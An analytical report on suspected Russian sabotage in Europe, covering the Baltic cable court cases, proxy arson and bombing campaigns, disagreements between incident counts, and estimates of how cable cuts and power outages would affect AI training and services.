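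Under this reasoning, coastal states can strengthen a case simply by contacting a suspicious ship early and recording the crew's replies. This may help less with damage that occurs before the call. Estlink 2, by far the most expensive of the five cables to repair, failed almost three hours before the Finns asked about the anchors. Its owners are claiming about €105 million from the three officers, €55.3 million for repairs and €50 million for lost income. Even if they win, they may struggle to collect that much from ships' officers.

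The appeal judges sent the case back to the District Court for a trial on the merits. The parties had until 26 October to seek permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), published on 5 November, mentions no further appeal. The three officers have left Finland, which will make a trial harder to hold. If the appeal ruling stands, states will be able to prosecute damage to cables in international waters in more circumstances, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

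### The Fitburg: a finding of intent

The Fitburg left St Petersburg for Israel on 30 December 2025. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and carried 14 crew members from Russia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. The next morning it dragged its anchor chain, with the shank of a broken anchor on the end, along the bed of the Gulf of Finland for several hours. The chain crossed ten lines over 130 kilometres and damaged two of them.

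Prosecutors ruled out that the anchor had fallen by accident. They argued that ice had covered the anchor winch and the chain stopper, so nobody could have used them for some time. An uncontrolled fall would also have made a lot of noise and damaged the ship, and no one had noticed either (Perälä, 2026, *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?*). The captain and the boatswain, who is in charge of deck work, denied the charges and disputed Finland's right to try them.

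On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted both men of an aggravated offence and found that they had acted intentionally. Demokraatti reports that the judges found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg. *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (Perälä, 2026) reports that they concluded the crew had lowered it in Russian territorial waters. The court also found that both defendants knew the ship was dragging the anchor.

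The captain, Andrei Maksimenko, a Russian citizen, received three years and six months in prison. The boatswain, Vusal Majidov, from Azerbaijan, received two years and ten months. Both sentences exceeded the two-and-a-half-year minimum that prosecutors had sought. Besides the €1.9 million in joint damages, the captain must pay about €85,000. gCaptain reports that the captain will appeal and that the boatswain had not decided whether to appeal when the verdict came out. Finland has released the ship.

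The court claimed jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their consequences occurred in Finland. It held that Finland shares jurisdiction with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Demokraatti reports. Kimmo Nuotio, professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, said the court's reasoning rested on the appeal ruling in the Eagle S case. If an appeal court decided that the anchor had fallen by accident, it would remove the basis for the conviction and might also conclude that Finland had no right to hold the trial.

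An appeal could also test how the court assessed the danger. In the Eagle S case, it ruled that losing a major power cable and four telecom cables did not endanger Finnish society enough to count as aggravated criminal mischief. It also called the risk to further cables irrelevant. Yet it convicted the Fitburg's men of the same offence after damage to only two telecom cables, and its findings included the danger to the undamaged lines.

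Nuotio sees somewhat clearer signs of intent in the Fitburg case than in the Eagle S case, because there was no sign of equipment failure on the Fitburg. But he also notes that its anchor had lost its flukes, the broad arms that dig into the seabed, and that the judges said little about how. Part of what happened on board remains unexplained, though this does not undermine the finding that the men knew they were dragging something.

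The verdict also leaves open whether Russia ordered the damage. Neither Reuters nor Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports any finding that someone told the two men to damage the cables, or any finding about their motive. Reuters translates their offence as "aggravated sabotage", while the English version of the Eagle S judgment uses "aggravated criminal mischief". Prosecutors can prove that offence without showing that a foreign state was involved.

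The Fitburg's Russian captain, its departure from a Russian port and the lowering of its anchor in Russian waters make state involvement more plausible than in the Eagle S case, but this evidence is circumstantial. Someone other than the Russian state could have used the same ship and crew to damage the cables, and prosecutors would need evidence of contact with Russian officials to rule that out. The Fitburg is the strongest case that a crew damaged Baltic cables deliberately, but Russian sabotage has not yet been proven.

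### The exercise near Svalbard

The most direct allegation against the Russian state concerns an exercise, not a broken cable. In September 2026 Reuters reported, relying on unnamed Western officials, that the Russian military had tried to test new technology meant to disable undersea communication cables without leaving a trace. The officials said that GUGI, the Russian defence ministry's Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, which operates deep-diving vessels, had carried out the exercise that spring near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Britain and Norway warned Moscow in response, and MarineLink's headline credited NATO allies with disrupting the exercise.

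If the officials are right, part of the Russian military has been preparing to cut cables. That is better evidence of state intent than anything the Finnish courts have heard. But it does not connect GUGI with the Baltic breaks, where investigators traced the damage to merchant ships' anchors. Outsiders also cannot check the claim that the technology leaves no trace. An unexplained fault would not show that Russia had used it, since ordinary faults can also go unexplained.

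Leaving no marks on a cable would not necessarily protect the attacker. The allies evidently knew enough about the exercise to complain about it, and they could watch the vessels even if they learned nothing from the cable. They would also need less proof to issue a warning than to secure a conviction. A government can act on intelligence it would never show a judge, though it then has to ask the public to trust it.

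Courts could do little against GUGI. Articles 95 and 96 of UNCLOS give warships, and government ships used only for non-commercial service, complete immunity on the high seas from the jurisdiction of every state except their own. Finland could try the Fitburg's captain because he worked on a merchant ship. If a Russian naval vessel cut the same cables in the same place, Finland could protest, impose sanctions or retaliate, but it could not prosecute the crew in the same way.

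The CIA also warned Poland that Russia could damage cables between Europe and the United States, according to a Newsweek report that Meduza cites. This too is a second-hand account of an intelligence assessment, and it concerns a possible future attack. It is further evidence that Western governments take the threat seriously, but not evidence about who broke the Baltic cables.

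## How does the suspected Russian sabotage campaign on land work?

Investigators have traced attacks on land much closer to the Russian state than attacks at sea. Arsonists leave DNA, phone messages, travel records and accomplices, and police can often arrest them in the country they attacked. Several governments have used such evidence to blame Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for particular attacks. Courts have convicted some of the people who carried them out, but the officers who allegedly gave the orders are usually in Russia.

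### From the Kremlin to a stranger on Telegram

CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* describes a chain of command that starts with Vladimir Putin. Around 2022 Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior official in Putin's office, set up committees that assign the intelligence services tasks in particular countries. Another committee, under the Security Council's secretary, Sergei Shoigu, authorises violent operations. The GRU runs most of these operations, and its deputy head, Andrei Averyanov, created a Service for Special Activities to carry them out. Investigators linked one part of that service, Unit 29155, to the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in England. Another part, Unit 54654, places operatives abroad under long-term cover and recruits contractors through front companies.

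Outsiders can check little of this. In a November 2026 study, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, makes the more cautious claim that the Kremlin probably sets the priorities and leaves the intelligence services to manage the operations. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises the study.

Russian officers now carry out few of the attacks themselves. Western governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officials between February 2022 and October 2024, so Russia's intelligence services had to find other people. Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk-intelligence firm Dragonfly cited in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

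Their replacements are proxies, people who act for a state without belonging to it. IISS describes most as unskilled, and many as criminals or vulnerable people recruited online. A smaller but growing group can handle harder jobs, including some with explosives. Russian officers keep the most important targets for themselves.

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, gives the fullest account of the recruits and covers 172 perpetrators. Money motivated all but one of them, though 26 also clearly supported the Kremlin. Forty-four had criminal records and eleven were under 18. The largest group came from former Soviet countries, above all Ukraine, and lived in Europe, where they were in debt, out of work or in low-paid jobs. About half of the 172 lived outside the country they attacked and went there only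 for the job.

Recruiters usually start with a simple task for very little money, then offer more as the tasks become more serious. Some find teenagers on TikTok or Telegram and present the work as a game. One network of Telegram channels offered people in Britain £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Most recruits who travel abroad for a job receive a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of Russia often receive several thousand for more ambitious attacks.

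Researchers often call such people "disposable agents", as the British defence think tank RUSI does in a study covered by Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*. ICCT found that about 90 per cent worked with at least one other person, though the term suggests a loner whom handlers use once. In September 2024, for example, a GRU network tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's army. A Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain for the second, but could not set the equipment alight. A Colombian in Spain acted as intermediary, and a Cuban went to assess the damage. If police catch one member of such a group, that person may lead them only to another foreigner who knows little about the client.

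### What the sponsor gains and loses

Proxies are paid little, and the damage they do can cost far more. S&P Global (2025) estimates that the campaign's indirect losses are likely to be several times the direct ones. Companies have to pay for guards and insurance, and police have to investigate even clumsy attempts.

They also make it easier to deny responsibility. A recruit may not know what is in a package or who is paying for its delivery, so even a full confession may not implicate Moscow. Norwegian intelligence, which CSIS quotes, thinks Russia wants to avoid anything that could trigger Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. A fire started by a petty criminal is unlikely to trigger it.

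A sponsor that uses proxies gives up skill and control. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, pointed out that proxies are less professional than officers and lack diplomatic immunity, which makes them easier to stop. Richard Moore, then head of the foreign intelligence agency, MI6, called the criminals whom Russia hires unreliable. They may botch the job, take the money and do nothing, or do more harm than the sponsor wanted. *Testing the waters* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that monitors political violence, mentions a man from Donetsk who accidentally set off his own explosives in a hotel near Paris.

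Arrests are much more common in some countries than in others. IISS recorded 29 incidents linked to Russia in Poland in the year to September 2026, of which 16 ended in arrests, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states since 2022, but only 69 for 210 incidents in Germany, France and Britain. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests. The type of incident explains part of the difference, because police have made no arrests over drones, ships or cyberattacks.

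An arrest harms the recruit far more than it harms the GRU, which can hire a replacement for a few hundred euros. It does more damage to the GRU if it exposes an intermediary or gives a government enough evidence to accuse Russia publicly.

### Parcels, fires and a railway

In July 2024, parcels caught fire at logistics sites in Leipzig, Birmingham and Jabłonów in Poland, and the authorities foiled a fourth attempt. A Polish prosecutor said the organisers were testing a route for sending similar parcels to the United States and Canada. German police concluded that such a fire would have been hard to put out on most aircraft, so the plot could have killed many people. The US government privately warned Russia not to go further, according to a New York Times report that ACLED cites. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland later charged at least 20 people with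 terrorism-related offences.

Two months before the parcels, arsonists set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius and, three days later, destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping complex with about 1,400 shops and service outlets. In May 2025 the Polish justice and interior ministers said their investigators had established that Russian intelligence ordered the Warsaw fire, and Poland closed the Russian consulate in Kraków.

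In November 2025 a Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian, who was 17 at the time of the Vilnius fire, to three years and four months in prison for it. Prosecutors traced the order to the GRU and said the organisers had promised €10,000 and a car. A British court sentenced Dylan Earl, an adult who had approached the Russians himself, to 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. These convictions are firmer evidence than a government's accusation because a court tested each case, but neither court tried a Russian officer.

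The Polish railway attack of November 2025 was more dangerous, though nobody was hurt. On 15 November an explosion damaged the track near the village of Mika, on a line from Warsaw to Lublin that carries supplies towards Ukraine. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said the attackers had probably meant to destroy a train. Elsewhere on the line, a train with almost 500 people on board stopped after a broken overhead cable smashed several of its windows, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

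ICCT identifies the attackers as three Ukrainians who entered Poland for the attack and went straight back to Belarus. One had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time and had taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine. Poland is unlikely to put the three on trial, because Belarus is Russia's closest ally. Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure and closed Russia's last consulate in the country, in Gdańsk.

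### The cyberattack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported a month later that the attackers' only aim was destruction, and compared the attacks to arson. Grid operators lost contact with the farms' control systems, but the farms kept generating electricity and the plant kept supplying heat.

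Specialists disagree about which Russian group carried out the attack. CERT Polska linked it to a hacking group that American officials associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET, a Slovak security company, instead suspected, with only medium confidence, Sandworm, a GRU unit that had previously cut off power in Ukraine. The evidence for both attributions points to Russia, but no court has tested it.

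Of all the land cases, this one bears most directly on AI infrastructure and least resembles the others. The hackers did not need to send a recruit into Poland, and police had nobody to arrest there. But such an attack takes expertise that the GRU can't hire on Telegram for a few hundred euros, and even these hackers failed to turn off the heat or the power.

### Leipzig and the German response

On the night of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives lay near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. The Ukrainian carrier Antonov Airlines has operated from there since Russian forces destroyed its base near Kyiv. Police used a robot to remove the detonator. A US defence official said that the explosives were military-grade and that American intelligence had traced the drone to a Russian service (Kottasová and Shukla, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for drone attack on Leipzig airport*).

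German investigators believe the bomb failed to go off only because the detonator did not work, according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026). The article draws on files that the newspaper Welt am Sonntag obtained. The files name two suspects, including Oleg L., a Russian whom German agencies believe to be a GRU officer and who apparently handled the preparations. The agencies already knew of his possible GRU ties when he landed in Berlin, but did not watch him. Investigators think he is now in Russia.

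The other suspect, a Belarusian named Andrei K., left DNA on an antenna used to control the drones. The DNA matched police records in Finland, where he was a theft suspect, and in Lithuania. He is also suspected of burning down a hardware store in the Polish city of Łódź in 2024. The newspaper Bild reported that a DNA trace from the Leipzig investigation matched one from the DHL fire there two years earlier, but did not say whose DNA it was. If both reports are right, some of the same people were still active two years later, despite the arrests over the parcels.

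Accounts of the other drones differ. According to Welt am Sonntag's files, three drones were planned, and two were destroyed on take-off. Kottasová and Shukla report that a second flying object hit a cargo plane near the airport and slightly damaged it. They add that German media wrote of a third drone in a field about a week later.

Germany formally accused Russia on 1 September. It closed the Russian consulate in Bonn and the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, tightened entry checks on Russians and raised its threat level from "general" to "high". Russia responded by closing the Goethe-Institut's cultural centres and withdrawing its consent for the German consulate in St Petersburg. Germany is also improving its defences. *Germany accuses Russia of a drone bomb attempt at Leipzig* (Stanovych, 2026) describes a system at the country's eight biggest airports that detects drones on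 approach and departure routes and alerts the police, who still have to stop the drones.

Germany made that accusation in less than a month, whereas Poland took a year to blame Russia for the Warsaw fire. Russia can therefore lose deniability quickly when an attack fails and leaves the equipment behind. The response was still diplomatic, and Russia could answer it with almost identical measures.

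### Why the counts disagree

Researchers who have tried to measure the whole campaign have reached very different results. ACLED, CSIS, ICCT, IISS, Dragonfly and the Associated Press (AP) news agency each keep a count, and AJC describes AP's method. The first IISS count appears in *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West. Data analysis*, by the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua.

| Count | Period | What it includes | When Russia counts as responsible | Totals |
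|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | January 2022 – March 2025 | Attacks and plots with physical effects; most cyberattacks left out | At least three credible sources, plus expert review | 2022: 3; 2023: 12; 2024: 34 |
| IISS, first study (Texty.org.ua) | 2022–2024 | Confirmed and suspected sabotage and other hybrid attacks | Open sources | 2022: 6; 2023: 13; 2024: 44 |
| IISS, second study (The Insider; Meanwhile in Ukraine) | Latest year: October 2025 – September 2026 | Sabotage, reconnaissance and intimidation | Link to Russian intelligence | Sabotage up 16% on the year before |
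| AP (AJC; Insurance Journal) | From February 2022 | Sabotage, killings, vandalism, cyberattacks, propaganda, spying | Western officials blamed Russia, its proxies or Belarus | Early 2025: 59; December 2025: 145 |
| ICCT | February 2022 – February 2026 | Attacks and plots, including vandalism and surveillance | Evidence strong enough to blame the Kremlin with confidence | 151 |
| ACLED | January 2022 – April 2025 | Damage, serious disruption, surveillance of sensitive sites | One credible source reports a suspicion | 190, more than half of them in 2024 |
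| Dragonfly (Cole) | January 2022 – August 2026 | Hybrid incidents, including stray military drones | "Potentially linked" to Russia | Over 800; 2023: 59; 2024: 177; January–August 2026: 194 |

Much of the gap between counts comes from the standard of proof. CSIS requires three sources and counts 49 attacks for 2022 to 2024, while ACLED requires one and lists 190 events over a slightly longer period. ACLED also warns that its label does not mean Russia was responsible. Its list excludes cases in which Russia has been clearly identified, which it records separately.

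The rest depends on what counts as an incident. Drone overflights make up 59 of ACLED's 190 events, more than any other type, while arson makes up only 12. Stray military drones from the war in Ukraine account for over a third of Dragonfly's incidents in 2026. These drones may be Russian without being sabotage, since jamming or a fault can send a drone across a border. AP's total includes propaganda and spying, which CSIS does not count.

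Recent figures also change as investigations end, so an apparent fall in the latest months of any count may only mean that police have not finished investigating. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025, including 20 in 2024. ACLED saw a lull by March 2025 and suggested that Donald Trump's overtures to Moscow might explain it, but ICCT later found eight more cases from early that year.

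The second IISS study is the best evidence for 2026 because it separates sabotage from everything else. Arson cases rose from 7 to 14 and cases with explosives from 4 to 11. The percentages that The Insider reports imply a total of about 90 Russian operations, down from about 100 the year before. Russia thus seems to have carried out fewer operations overall but a larger number of violent ones. Dragonfly instead reports an increase of 62 per cent, but its count covers different months and includes the stray drones. The new IISS figures can't be compared with those in its first study because the researchers widened the dataset.

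CSIS, Dragonfly and the first IISS study all found a steep rise in suspected Russian attacks from 2023 to 2024. The rise is believable because they used different methods. No exact number of Russian attacks is reliable, though, so any figure should be given with its source.

### Denials and doubts

Meduza's *There has to be a cost* (2025) reports that Kremlin officials have repeatedly rejected accusations of sabotage. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did so again in September 2026. After Leipzig, Putin accused Germany of planting the evidence but offered no proof. These denials are little evidence either way, because Russia would issue them whether or not it was guilty.

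Sceptics argue more convincingly that early suspicions can mislead, as when European officials first suspected Russia of the Nord Stream bombing. ACLED itself cites that case, along with the fires that stopped high-speed trains around Paris before the 2024 Olympics. Far-left groups claimed responsibility for the fires, though the French authorities did not rule out Russia. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but the police rarely found out who was behind them.

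Drone sightings are especially doubtful. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 European drone scares from the autumn of 2025 and found no evidence of a drone in many of them. Lights in the sky are easy to misjudge, and people report more of them when drones are in the news.

Even the stricter lists contain weak cases. CSIS discusses an explosion at a BAE Systems arms plant in Wales as part of the Russian campaign, but adds that the company's own investigation found no evidence of sabotage. It also includes the cable break involving the Vezhen, which Sweden ruled an accident. Choppy seas and an inept crew apparently were enough to explain that break, although ACLED asserted that such factors could not by themselves explain the Baltic incidents.

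These doubts reduce the totals more than they weaken the case that a campaign exists. The convictions in Vilnius and London and the DNA from Leipzig do not depend on incident counts. Even if every drone sighting and cable incident is excluded, there are still dozens of fires, parcels and bombs to explain, many of them aimed at companies and routes that supply Ukraine.

### Power, communications and data centres

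Few of the known attacks hit anything that AI depends on. CSIS classed 21 per cent of its cases, or about ten, as attacks on critical infrastructure, but that group includes pipelines and the disputed cable breaks. In the second IISS study, 7 per cent of operations in the latest year, or about six, concerned energy, and some of those may have been reconnaissance. Military industry accounted for 28 per cent and transport for 22 per cent. None of the targets that CSIS, ACLED and ICCT describe in detail is a data centre.

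Saboteurs have targeted communications sites more since the IISS study's cut-off date. In October 2026 arsonists attacked a Starlink ground station near Warsaw. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, an American satellite internet service. Poland blamed Russian intelligence. The Insider reports that a fire also damaged a Starlink station in Bulgaria, and that Lithuanian police connected arson attacks on Starlink in three EU countries to the same group. Turkey detained 85 members of a gang with alleged links to the Polish attack. If the Polish accusation is right, Russia can hire an existing criminal organisation to attack communications equipment in several countries within weeks.

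The choice of Starlink also suggests why data centres have so far escaped attack. Most of the targets help Ukraine fight, and AI laboratories mostly do not, though a data centre that served Ukraine's army might already be at risk. The small number of attacks on power and computing therefore reflects Russia's aims in this war, and is a poor guide to what its proxies could do if those aims changed.

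Some evidence suggests that Russia is preparing to attack a wider range of targets. Polish police arrested five people whom they accused of carrying out tasks for Russian intelligence, including photographing critical infrastructure. ACLED recorded almost 40 unidentified drones over infrastructure in northern Europe, many of them near energy sites, though some sightings may be mistaken. Riehle, who studies Russian intelligence, points out that the Soviet KGB kept files on infrastructure targets for use in the tense period before a war. He reads the sabotage since 2023 as a return to that kind of planning. But an agency preparing for war would normally save its best targets until it needed them, and burning down shops does not fit that pattern well.

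Power lines also attract saboteurs other than Russians. On 1 September 2026, the day Germany accused Moscow over Leipzig, saboteurs caused two short circuits on a high-voltage line near one of the country's largest power plants. Power was cut briefly, and the grid operator soon had every line working again. Brandenburg's interior minister said the culprits might be a foreign power or left-wing activists.

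## How much would cutting cables or power slow AI work?

None of the well-documented sabotage attacks in Europe hit a data centre, so nobody has measured what such an attack would do to AI work there. But engineers have measured what happens to internet traffic when sea cables break, and Berlin's grid operator has published how long it took to restore power after two arson attacks. These figures concern ordinary internet users and households, so applying them to AI requires tracing the effects of the damage to the chips and working out what would still function at each step.

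### From a broken cable to a slower connection

When a cable breaks, the equipment at each end starts sending data by other routes, often within seconds or minutes. A longer route increases latency, the time data takes to arrive. If the other routes have too little capacity, data queues up and some of it never arrives (packet loss). Users usually notice this congestion much more than a slightly longer route.

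RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, has a network of devices that send one another test messages every four minutes. Aben used them in *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* to study the two Baltic cable breaks of November 2024. After the cable between Sweden and Lithuania failed, latency rose on 20 per cent of the measured paths between the two countries. It rose by 10 to 20 milliseconds on the worst-affected tenth of paths. After the C-Lion1 break a day later, latency rose on about 30 per cent of the paths between Finland and Germany, mostly by a few milliseconds.

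Neither break caused a visible increase in packet loss. The delays also appeared suddenly, as a detour would cause, while congestion would have built up gradually. Aben had only five devices in Lithuania and twelve in Finland, and he cautions that they may not represent whole countries. But Belson's *Resilient Internet connectivity in Europe mitigates impact from multiple cable cuts* reached a similar conclusion using traffic data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. It found no drop in the traffic Cloudflare was sending to users in any of the four countries.

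The Lithuanian cable's operator said the cable had carried about a third of the country's internet capacity, more than the fifth that Himka reports. Belson attributes the lack of disruption to the many other routes, including overland cables, more than 20 sea cables that land in Sweden and more than ten that land in Finland. Both broken cables were working again ten days after they failed, according to a timeline in *Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (Aben and Vaquero Ortiz, 2025).

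A later RIPE analysis, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024), found "an ample reservoir of decentralised connectivity" in the region. Aben is less sure that this connectivity would always be enough. His measurements cannot be used to predict what would happen if another link, or many, failed at the same time.

On 14 March 2024, a suspected underwater rockslide broke four cables off West Africa at once, and 13 countries had degraded service or almost none, according to Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024). Côte d'Ivoire had a near-total outage. Countries with access to an undamaged cable did better, and traffic on one such cable, Google's Equiano, rose fourfold. The first broken cable was back in full service on 6 April, and the operator of the last expected to finish repairs by mid-May.

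The same break disrupted Microsoft's online services in African countries it had not directly affected. Microsoft restored the services later that day by rerouting traffic, long before ships repaired any of the cables. A large technology company can therefore recover much faster than a country with few connections.

Microsoft did better still in September 2025, when four cables in the Red Sea failed, probably damaged by a ship. Traffic on Azure, its cloud service, continued uninterrupted over other routes, though with higher latency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025). Ordinary users fared worse. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, found slower connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan, according to Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia* (2025).

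A cable cut on land can also disrupt online services, even in a well-connected country. On 22 June 2026, users had problems with X, Reddit, Microsoft Teams, Amazon's cloud and other services while Cloudflare investigated a fibre cut in eastern North America (Combs 2026, *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services*). By early afternoon, Cloudflare had dealt with most of the congestion and packet loss (Schenck 2026, *Widespread internet outage knocks major sites and services offline*). If the fibre cut was the cause, it disrupted online services more visibly than the two Baltic breaks did, but the disruption lasted only hours.

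Spare routes may also be less independent than they look. Ponraj explains in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that many sea cables follow similar paths. Researchers often cannot tell which cable carries which traffic, so they may discover a shared weakness only after a failure.

### What AI needs from a cable

Training a model at a single site depends very little on the outside network. The heaviest traffic runs between chips in the same building or on the same campus, and the training data is normally already there. Staff need only a modest connection to monitor the run. The run could continue even if every sea cable to the country failed.

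Training across several sites is more exposed. Each site usually works on a different part of the data and calculates how the model should change. The sites exchange and combine these changes before taking the next step, so if one site's changes arrive late, the others may have to wait.

A small increase in latency would hardly slow a training run split between sites. Suppose each step takes ten seconds and includes one exchange between sites. An extra 20 milliseconds, the worst sort of delay in Aben's Swedish and Lithuanian data, would slow the run by 0.2 per cent. Losing capacity would be worse. If the exchange normally took two of those ten seconds, a cut that halved the capacity between the sites would stretch it to four, and the run would take 20 per cent longer.

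Developers can rely less on the links between sites by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges, usually with some loss of efficiency. If a link fails completely, they can continue at one site or pause until the link returns. The links between American sites run mainly over land in the United States, so damage in the Baltic would not affect them.

Users depend on cables most, because they have to reach the model. A chatbot usually takes seconds to write an answer, so a few extra milliseconds of delay make no difference. Text also needs little capacity, so congestion is more of a problem for voice and video. An outage like the one in Côte d'Ivoire would cut most users off from any model hosted abroad. The exchange points where West African networks swap local traffic kept working in 2024, so users could probably still have reached a model running inside the country.

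*Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) offers a rough check on how much cable breaks affect a computing network spread around the world. It compares cable faults with the number of reachable computers on the Bitcoin network. In 87 per cent of cases, that number changed by less than 5 per cent. After the West African break it fell by only 2.5 per cent, which is within the normal range, because the region had no more than seven of the computers. The comparison illustrates that a break has little effect on computing done elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about congestion because Bitcoin's computers exchange far less data than a training run does.

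### From a blackout to a restarted training run

Electricity is harder to reroute than data. *EnergyNet Explained* (2025) contrasts the internet's recovery in November 2024 with the weakness of centralised power grids under similar attacks. The paper promotes a decentralised alternative, but the contrast is fair for AI, because a training run can continue for days without the outside network but stops as soon as its chips lose power.

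A data centre that loses its grid supply switches first to batteries, which typically last for minutes, and then to generators. The generators can run until their stored fuel runs out, or longer if deliveries continue. Some AI sites also have their own power plants, so a grid failure may hardly affect them. Others may not have enough backup for every accelerator, because duplicating the power supply of a large site would be expensive.

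A power cut stops the training run and erases the accelerators' working memory. Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training, because individual chips often fail during large runs. After an outage, technicians restart and test the machines, then resume training from the latest checkpoint.

If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a blackout destroys at most an hour of work. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for power and restarting the machines. Repeated short outages could waste more time than one outage of the same total length, because each would require a restart.

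People using a model at the affected site lose service at once unless the company can send their requests elsewhere, which it can usually do if other sites have a copy of the model and spare capacity. In busy periods, users may get slower responses, and some may be refused service. Some customers also require their data to stay in a particular country or region, which limits where the company can send their requests.

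The delay would be much longer if the attack destroyed large electrical equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, are often built to order. In recent years, buyers have commonly waited two years or more for one. Grid companies keep some spares and can move equipment between sites, but a spare must match the voltage and size of the unit it replaces. A data centre with undamaged chips could therefore stay partly or completely idle for months.

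### Two blackouts in Berlin

Arsonists caused two long power cuts in Berlin within four months. Far-left groups claimed both attacks and no evidence ties either to Russia, but the repairs indicate how quickly a rich city can recover.

The first attack, on 9 September 2025, cut off about 50,000 customers in south-east Berlin. Crews had reconnected just under half of them by 8.15 that evening (Stromnetz Berlin, *2. Update*, 2025). On the second evening, 13,700 customers still had no power, and then a temporary line failed (Stromnetz Berlin, *4. Update*, 2025). The last customers got power back after about 60 hours, when crews finished an interim connection between two lines near the damage (Stromnetz Berlin, *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025). Investigators focused on domestic left-wing extremists and treated an online claim of responsibility as authentic (Particle.news,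 *Berlin Blackout Ends After Suspected Arson Attack*).

The second attack, on 3 January 2026, caused the longest power cut in the city since 1945. It affected about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west, in freezing weather. According to Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), crews restored power in stages over four days, starting by connecting some districts to neighbouring parts of the grid. They also took emergency generators to care homes and other priority sites. A temporary high-voltage line let them reconnect everyone else on 7 January, after about 100 hours. Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* reports that the Vulkangruppe, a far-left extremist group, claimed responsibility and that the authorities confirmed the claim was genuine.

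Temporary connections ended both blackouts long before permanent repairs were complete. After the January attack, Stromnetz Berlin expected to need until the end of 2026 to return the grid to its original condition. An attacker who wants to stop computers for a year therefore has to cause damage that takes a year to repair and also prevent engineers from bypassing it.

A very large AI site might wait longer for power than Berlin's households did. On average, 45,000 German households use about 15 to 20 megawatts, whereas the largest AI sites need hundreds of megawatts or more. Engineers would find it much harder to improvise a temporary line for that much power, and the authorities would probably give priority to homes and hospitals. The Berlin fires damaged lines and cables, which crews could bypass, so they are a poor guide to how long a site would wait for a replacement for a large transformer.

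Unlike most of Berlin's households, an AI developer may have its own generators and other sites where it can send work. Even if a site stood idle for the full 100 hours, it would miss less than 5 per cent of a 90-day training run.

### Where the computing power is

A saboteur in Europe could not reach most of the world's AI capacity. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated each country's share from customs records, which capture most advanced AI chips because almost all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part. The United States has obtained 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

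An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which counted clusters of AI chips in May 2025, gave similar results. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance and China 15 per cent, while Germany and France had marginal shares. China's actual share may be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

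Figures for Europe as a whole are harder to find. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union's share at under 5 per cent. The newsletter does not explain the calculation, and its figure leaves out Britain and Norway. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a share of around 5 per cent for Europe in 2031, which would not be a large increase.

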